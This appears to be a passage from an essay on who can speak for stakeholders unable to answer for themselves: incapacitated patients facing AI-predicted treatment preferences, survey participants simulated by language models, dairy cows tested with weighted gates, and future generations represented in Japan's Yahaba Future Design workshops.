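*Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (2024), an editorial published by Bioethics Today, describes a woman who has spent almost a week on a ventilator and whose kidneys are starting to fail. Her children must decide about dialysis while trying to recall anything she said that might guide them. The editorial raises the concern that families in this position would find it hard to resist a number that looks like an answer. Other critics fear that relatives who disagree with the software would have to prove their case.

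Leaving these decisions to relatives also hurts them. HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden* summarises a review by Wendler and Rid of 40 studies covering 2,854 people who had made such decisions. Many suffered emotionally, sometimes for years. A prediction might relieve a daughter who fears that she alone chose her mother's death, but it might equally distress a son who decided against what it predicted.

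Earp and colleagues would make the tool optional for families, unless the patient had asked for it, and keep people responsible for the decision. They also think relatives who disagree with the software might notice that they are following their own wishes rather than the patient's. To reduce the pressure on relatives, a doctor could ask for their view and reasons before showing them the prediction. The objection is weakest for patients who have no relatives or close friends, since the alternative may be a doctor who has never heard them speak. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the page of a project in Singapore, lists people ageing alone among those the project is meant to help.

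### Language models that answer for living people

Software can also imitate people who are able to answer for themselves. Some researchers and companies have proposed replacing participants in surveys and product tests with language models, often by instructing a model to answer as a person of a given age, race or gender. This costs far less than recruiting people, and supporters hope it will also make data more diverse by including groups that are hard to reach.

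Agnew and colleagues examine these proposals in *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) and argue that replacing participants with models undermines three values: representing participants' interests, giving them some power over the result, and letting researchers come to understand people by dealing with them. Even a perfect imitation would not give participants that power. A model playing a San Francisco parent might well mention that the walk to school is too steep, but a real parent can also complain to the school board when it ignores her.

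Existing imitations are far from perfect. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson explain why in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025). Online text seldom shows who wrote it, and outsiders write much of the text that mentions a group, so a model imitating a blind person may sound like a sighted person's idea of one. Training also rewards the most likely reply, so simulated members of a group may give nearly the same answer when real members would disagree.

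The researchers compared four models with 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities, and found evidence of both problems. They are also concerned that instructing a model to answer "as a woman" treats gender as the source of a person's opinions. The models are now old, so the size of these effects may have changed, but the researchers argue that newer models will have the same problems if developers train them the same way.

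This sameness would hide minority views in a survey, just as the simple predictor missed the 25 patients who wanted treatment. If three-quarters of a group favour a rule and every simulated member gives the typical answer, a designer will see unanimous support. Simulating ten thousand people instead of a hundred would make this false result look more certain without correcting it.

Simulation is easier to defend when it supports research on people than when it replaces that research. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) rejects replacement but accepts using models to complement human participants. A researcher might use one to find confusing questions in a draft survey, or to try out a hypothesis before testing it on people. Wang and colleagues also accept simulation in cases where taking part could harm someone. For example, an interviewer could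 practise with a model before asking homeless people about violence. They found that giving the model a name common in a group, instead of a label for the group, made its answers more realistic, though such techniques only reduced the problems.

If participants consent, a designer could also use interview-based models like Park and colleagues' to estimate participants' views on questions that come up later, and then check a sample of the estimates with them. Those models were less biased across racial and political groups than models given only demographic details, but the designer would first have to interview each person for two hours.

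S's family would turn to a prediction because nobody can ask her. The pantry clients in Pittsburgh and Kiva's borrowers are hard to reach, but they can answer. A designer who simulates them to save money should at least show the results to some real clients or borrowers and let them correct the model's mistakes. The designer could also ask those people the original questions.

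## Animals and future people: stakeholders who have never been able to answer

S, the young woman in a vegetative state, once had views about her life, so her family and doctors can look for evidence of them. Dairy cows have never had opinions about the software that runs their barns, and many people who will be alive in 2060 do not exist yet. Baum names animals and future generations among the groups designers leave out when deciding who has standing, but the obstacles to including them differ between the two.

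A cow has preferences, and researchers can observe what she seeks and avoids, but nobody can describe a software setting to her and ask what she thinks of it. People born in the 2050s will be able to discuss software, but they don't yet have any preferences or behaviour to observe. Some of their preferences will also depend on choices made before their birth, since a town that builds roads instead of railways will raise people who expect to drive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies even affect which people are born, because they change who meets whom and when, so anyone who speaks for future people is not representing a fixed group.

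### A gate between the barn and the field

On a farm with milking robots, a cow walks into the milking box by herself, usually because the machine gives her feed. The software identifies her by her collar or ear tag and checks whether she is due for milking. If she is, a robotic arm attaches the cups to her teats, and if not, the exit opens. Sensors track her movement, chewing and milk, and the software alerts the farmer when she seems ill or ready to breed. Some farms add an automatic gate that lets recently milked cows out to the field and turns the others back.

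The farmer chooses the settings. A strict rule at the field gate keeps the robot in use, and a lenient one gives the cows more time outside. Many farms have no such gate because the cows never go out. In the United States, fewer than 5% of about 10 million milking cows can reach pasture during the grazing season (von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues, 2017, *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed*). To take the cows' interests into account, a farmer would need to know how much going out matters to them.

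### Choosing and pushing

The simplest way to find out what an animal prefers is a choice test, which offers two or more options and records which one the animal picks most often, eats most of or spends most time with. In *Dairy cow preference for different types of outdoor access*, Smid, Weary and colleagues let cows choose at night between pasture and an outdoor area of sand, to test whether cows who leave the barn want grass or just open air. *The Influence of Different Types of Outdoor Access on Dairy Cattle Behavior* reports that cows in different studies spent from 8% to 72% of their available time on pasture.

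A choice test, like a pairwise comparison in a survey, shows which option the cow prefers but not how much she cares. Effort tests address this by making her work for what she chooses. In 1983 the biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins borrowed the idea of elastic demand from economics for this purpose. If people keep buying bread as its price rises, their demand for it is inelastic, and bread is probably a necessity. If they soon stop buying something, they can do without it. Effort tests raise the effort required instead of the price, for instance by making the animal walk further or push a heavier door. The most effort she will make is a measure of what the reward is worth to her.

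Von Keyserlingk and colleagues tested 22 pregnant Holstein cows with a weighted gate. In the first phase, fresh feed lay behind the gate. The cows could start pushing an hour and a half after each milking, when they are keen to eat, and had two and a half hours to get through. The weight started at 7 kg, and the researchers added 7 kg a day until a cow failed to open the gate in two consecutive sessions. In the second phase, the gate led to a pasture 12 metres from the barn. The cows had already spent five days on that pasture, so they knew what was there. They could now eat fresh feed indoors without pushing the gate.

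On average, the heaviest gate a cow opened weighed 36.9 kg for feed and 31.2 kg for pasture, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected the cows to work harder for food, but 59% pushed at least as hard for pasture. The cows pushed 29.3 kg to get out after the evening milking, compared with 23.6 kg in the morning. This fits earlier studies in which cows stayed indoors on hot days and went out at night.

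The paper's title goes slightly further than the experiment supports. With so few cows, a statistical test could easily miss a real difference of several kilograms, and the cows did push more for feed on average. Every cow also did the feed phase first, so she had more practice with the gate by the time it led to pasture. But the average gap was less than one 7 kg step, and feed is a demanding comparison when cows are hungry at feeding time. Even on a cautious reading, the results show that going outside matters a lot to these cows.

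If a farmer can open the field gate for only part of the day, the evening is the better choice. The gate could also provide a further test of each cow's preference by recording how often she comes to it and finds it closed. A herd average hides the difference between a cow who never wants to go out and one who tries six times a night, but software that already identifies every animal could treat them differently.

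### What a push on a gate leaves out

Animals sometimes work for things they don't need. *A Case for Eustress in Grazing Animals* describes cattle that pushed a gate to get forage even though plenty of the same forage was available in an open feeder. Their pen was barren, and they may have pushed the gate just for something to do. Von Keyserlingk's cows were not hungry when they pushed towards the pasture, but they may have wanted the grass, the space, or a change from the barn. Each of these would call for a different remedy, and a better barn might be enough for a bored cow.

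The results also depend on the animal's past experience. The cows that spent only 8% of their time on pasture had grown up indoors, which may explain their lack of interest. A farmer could therefore raise calves in a shed and then truthfully report that they prefer it. This is the same problem of adaptive preferences as in the San Francisco schools, and a similar solution is to let the animals get used to the better option before testing them. Weather also affects what cows choose. *Organic Milk Production and Dairy Farming Constraints and Prospects* notes that cows stay inside more on rainy days, and that forcing them to remain on pasture in hot weather harms their welfare.

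A cow may also want something that will harm her later. Cows that get into a grain store will gorge themselves, and the acid this produces in the rumen can kill them. An effort test would record a strong demand for grain. For this reason, Dawkins defined good welfare as animals being healthy and having what they want, and health has to be assessed separately. Cows' preference for pasture is mostly consistent with their health, since cows on pasture are, at least in some circumstances, less prone to lameness and udder infections than cows kept indoors.

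Other options cannot be tested. A cow cannot push towards a type of barn that nobody has built. She can show that the robot's arm frightens her, but not what she thinks of the monitoring software, because it affects her through decisions she cannot connect to it. The collar that detects an infection early may also show that her milk yield is falling, and the farmer may send her to slaughter as a result. She cannot know this, whereas parents in Allegheny County knew that a score could lead to a visit from an investigator.

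### Consent by proxy and consent by walking away

Clara Mancini, who studies how animals use technology, proposed in 2017 that researchers should obtain two kinds of consent when they work with animals. Mancini and Nannoni's *Relevance, Impartiality, Welfare and Consent* (2022) describes both. One of these, mediated consent, comes from people who understand what the procedure will mean for the animal, have legal authority over her, know both the species and the individual, and have an interest in putting her welfare first. Different people can meet different conditions, as long as someone meets each one.

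An animal gives contingent consent by taking part when she is free not to. She must be able to explore the equipment first, choose how and at what pace to engage, and leave at any point, which requires escape routes and a comfortable place to go. Researchers have to keep watching for signs of dissent, because a small change in the surroundings may change her mind. Both kinds of consent are needed, because a proxy can foresee risks that the animal cannot, such as infection, while only the animal knows whether the room frightens her that day.

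Mancini and Nannoni are writing about research, but the distinction is just as useful on a farm. A cow walks into a milking robot of her own accord, but how far this counts as contingent consent depends partly on the layout of the barn. In some barns she can lie down, eat and drink without going near the robot. In others, one-way gates put the robot between her bed and her food, so she goes hungry if she refuses to visit it. A full udder also becomes painful, and a cow with no calf to feed has no other way to relieve it. Counting voluntary visits would therefore overstate her consent. It would be more informative to see whether she still comes when the food is elsewhere, and whether she hesitates at the entrance.

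She cannot take the collar off, however, so only mediated consent is possible. The farmer has legal authority and probably knows her better than anyone, but he also sells her milk. Mancini and Nannoni acknowledge that an owner's decisions may not match an animal's best interests, and that animals in veterinary care may sometimes be safer outside the consent process.

Mancini and Nannoni's framework is stricter than the usual rules for animal experiments, which let researchers harm animals if the expected benefit to society is large enough. It requires research to benefit the animals who take part, and it puts their interests before those of science. The requirement also has a practical side, since, as Mancini and Nannoni point out, mice could not help design a touchscreen for macaques that mice will never use.

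Contingent consent can't give animals an absolute veto in everyday care, because most cows would walk away from a hoof trimming or an injection that they need. A proxy who overrides a cow's refusal claims to know her interests better than she does, and is sometimes right. It would be reasonable to require the proxy to show that the procedure benefits that cow, and not only the herd or the farm's milk income.

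### Whether language models weigh harm to animals

A farmer might also ask a chatbot what to do about a lame cow, and the answer could affect the cow as much as the robot does. *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (Kanepajs et al., 2025) introduces AnimalHarmBench, a test of whether such answers make harm to animals more or less likely. It has 1,850 questions taken from the titles of Reddit posts and 2,500 that combine 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. Some ask openly how to treat an animal, some describe a practical problem in which an animal could get hurt, and some ask how much it is worth paying to prevent harm. Other language models judged the answers, and the researchers corrected for the judges' tendency to favour their own output. They found significant differences between models, between kinds of animal and between situations.

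*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested language models for speciesism, which means treating a being as less important because of its species. The models reliably recognised speciesist statements among 1,003 test items but seldom condemned them. Their questionnaire answers were slightly less speciesist than people's, but when they had to choose, they were more likely than people to save one human over several animals. When writing freely, they often made excuses for harming farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are better evidence of how to test for such attitudes than of what current models will write.

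Animals had no part in setting either study's standard. AnimalHarmBench used software to apply the researchers' own definition of harm. The second study partly used human opinion as its standard, and most humans eat meat. A model that repeats the common view that dairy farming is acceptable would look normal by one standard and harmful by another. Both papers acknowledge that the morals involved are contested, but their scores mean little to a reader who doesn't know whose morals they apply.

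Part of the standard could come from the animals. Effort tests have established a few facts about what cows, hens and mink will work for, and an examiner could check whether a chatbot's advice takes those facts into account. If a farmer asks whether his cows would miss the pasture if he kept them in all summer, it would be wrong to answer that they would not care, whatever one thinks of dairy farming. These facts cannot settle how to weigh a cow's evening outside against the farmer's income, so people will still have to write that part of the standard.

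### Residents who travelled to 2060

Future people cannot express their preferences, so the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues have tried asking living people to stand in for them. Saijo (2020), *Future Design*, reviews this approach. The best-known trials took place in Yahaba, a town of about 27,000 people in northern Japan, and dealt with public policy, such as water pipes and municipal housing, not with automated systems.

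The national government had told every municipality to write a long-term vision for 2060. From November 2015 to March 2016, Yahaba held monthly workshops with four teams of five or six residents. Two teams discussed the future as themselves. The other two imagined they had travelled to 2060 in a time machine and worked out what they would want the town of 2015 to do. The two sides could then negotiate.

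The teams speaking as themselves started from present problems and wanted results soon, such as shorter waiting lists for nurseries and better care for the elderly. They took existing institutions as given and compared Yahaba with its neighbours. The teams speaking as residents of 2060 were more willing to change institutions, and built their plans around the town's lasting resources. To raise the population, for example, the first group proposed free medical care for children, while the second set no population target and expected people to come if the town was a good place to live. In interviews six months later, several people who had played future residents said they had enjoyed it and still found themselves thinking that way.

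In a second trial in early 2017, each person played both parts. The organisers invited 1,000 randomly chosen residents, and 26 took part. They discussed public buildings and housing as themselves in the first session and as future residents in the second, when they wore festival coats to remind them of their role. In the third, they could take either point of view. By the end, many held both at once, and those who did so most strongly also felt most responsible for the problems. But people who attend three sessions on municipal housing are presumably more public-spirited than most, and only 20 of the 26 filled in the last questionnaire.

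The town also held Future Design workshops on its water supply in 2017. The residents proposed higher water charges to maintain the system, and the next year the town collected an extra 6% with little opposition. In 2018 the mayor declared Yahaba a Future Design town. According to Osaka University, whose researchers worked on the project, the town applied the method to its main administrative plan in 2019.

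The role-play may not explain the residents' remarkable request for a larger bill. Yahaba had been running ordinary workshops about its waterworks since 2008, and Saijo reports that these had already taught participants not to take cheap, reliable water for granted. No similar town went through the same years without the role-play, so nobody can say how much the role-play added.

### A game with descendants

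Laboratory experiments can make that comparison. Saijo describes a game, devised by Kamijo and colleagues, in which groups of three students acted as successive generations. The first group chose between option A, worth $36, and option B, worth $27, and split the money. If it chose A, both options shrank by $9 for the next group, and if it chose B, they stayed the same. Each choice of A therefore gives a group $9 more and costs every later group $9. Over four generations, always choosing B yields $108, while always choosing A yields $90.

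Without a representative, 7 of 25 groups (28%) chose B. In another 35 groups, the researchers told one of the three students to negotiate on behalf of the later generations, although that student's pay still depended on the group's own choice. Of these groups, 21 (60%) chose B. Just over half of their ordinary members also ended up favouring B, compared with 28% of students in groups with no representative, so the representatives did not simply outvote the others.

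Some of this may be obedience, since professors had given the students the instruction. The effect also didn't appear everywhere. In Bangladesh, a representative raised the share choosing B from 74% to 86% in the rural district of Bogra but made no difference in Dhaka, the capital, where the share was 31% without one and 29% with one. In response, Saijo changed the procedure. Everyone first imagined being the next generation and made a request to the present one, then chose as themselves. If the two answers differed, they took a majority vote. With this procedure, 85% of choices were for B.

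The game also removes the hardest part of speaking for future people, which is knowing what they will want. The student representing later groups knew that those groups wanted more money, but a resident of Yahaba who puts on a festival coat to speak for the people of 2060 does not know whether they will want a larger town hall, or one at all.

Giving votes to proxies can backfire. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed that parents cast extra votes for their children. When Kamijo and colleagues tried a version of this in the laboratory, half of the single-vote participants who had been choosing the option that was fair to the future switched to the one that benefited themselves. Perhaps they felt that somebody else was now responsible for the children. A designer who appoints one team member to speak for animals or future users should watch for the same reaction in everyone else.

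### What entitles a proxy to speak

A legitimate proxy should know the interests of those they represent, have no conflicting interests, and answer to someone who can correct or dismiss them. A patient's relatives often don't know the patient's interests well, as the low accuracy of their guesses showed, but courts can at least overrule them.

The cow is the easiest to learn about. A vet can examine her, a researcher can test her, and within a week the results may show that a proxy was wrong to claim she does not mind staying indoors. Proxies for future people can know their basic needs well but little else about them. Future people will need clean water, so a pipe that will burst in 2050 is bad for them whatever their tastes. Saijo's colleagues have developed an exercise called "Past Design" that suggests a way to test how far such knowledge extends. Participants look back at decisions from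 about 30 years ago and send advice to the people of that time. Today's residents are the future generation of the 1990s, so researchers could compare what officials then thought their successors would want with what those successors want now. If the gap were large, today's proxies would have good reason to speak only for basic needs such as clean water.

The farmer has a conflict of interest, and so does a vet who depends on his fees or a company that sells the robots. An animal protection group has no stake in the milk, but it may care more about ending dairy farming than about the settings of one gate. An inspector with a public salary comes closest to being disinterested, but she will know the individual cows less well than the farmer does. Dividing the role, as Mancini and Nannoni allow, is therefore better than looking for one ideal person. For future people the conflict is harder to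 avoid, because everyone now alive gains from passing burdens on to them. Yahaba's residents, for example, had to pay the higher water charges themselves. The experiments suggest that representing future people weakens self-interest, but about 30% of Kamijo's student representatives still preferred the option that paid their own group more.

Animals and future people differ most on the last condition. A cow cannot dismiss the farmer, but she can refuse to use the robot, and an official can act on that refusal if the law allows it. The people of 2060 cannot influence a workshop held in 2016, and anyone who dismisses their representative today belongs to the present generation, whose interests conflict with theirs. Hungary's independent parliamentary commissioner for future generations took office in 2008. In 2012 a new law reduced the post to a deputy of the general ombudsman, and the people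 the post was meant to protect could not object.

Saijo accepts that the legitimacy of such institutions is an open question, and his institute has adopted rules as a partial substitute. Researchers must not steer the participants, and an outsider must critically review each exercise. Repeating the exercise also helps, because each new group of residents can reject what the last one assumed. Hara, Ikenaga and Arai (2025), in *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply*, tried imaginary future generations with policymakers in a Japanese municipality. SOIF's *The promise of future design*, a sympathetic account from a British organisation concerned with long-term policy, rightly describes the method as role-play. It usefully changes how living people think, but it does not reveal what future people want.

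### Limits instead of questions

Some would conclude that the interests of animals and future people do not belong in preference elicitation, because other participants can outvote a proxy, and a cow's need to lie down in comfort should not depend on how well someone argues for it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose work Mancini and Nannoni draw on, holds that every animal is entitled to certain capabilities, including bodily health, social life and some control over its surroundings, up to a minimum level suited to its species. In her view, benefits to others do not justify taking these capabilities away. On this view, the law should fix the minimum first, and designers should consult people only about what remains.

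Some laws already set such limits. A 1988 Swedish law required farmers to let dairy cows graze in summer. Germany's constitution has an article that requires the state to protect animals and the natural foundations of life, with future generations in mind. In 2021 the country's constitutional court held that unborn people have no rights of their own yet, but that the state still has a duty to protect the conditions they will live in. The court used the article to strike down part of a climate law for leaving too much of the burden until after 2030, which the workshop participants in Yahaba had no power to do.

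The view is persuasive about what should happen when a proxy is weak, but it does not remove the need for one. Somebody has to decide how many hours a cow must spend outside and how much of a burden is too much. The German court sent the law back to parliament, whose members answer to living voters, rather than picking a new emissions target itself. A limit can also miss its purpose if nobody checks what those it protects prefer. If a rule guaranteed six hours of grazing but let the farmer choose the hours, the farmer could put cows in a field at noon in July and shut them in at night, the reverse of what they push for in effort tests. So the people who write the limits need those tests as much as the farmer does.

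We can't test what future people prefer, which is a reason to keep the limits few and aim them at damage that nobody can undo. The residents of 2060 can repeal a housing rule they find foolish, but they can't refill an aquifer that the town drained before they arrived.
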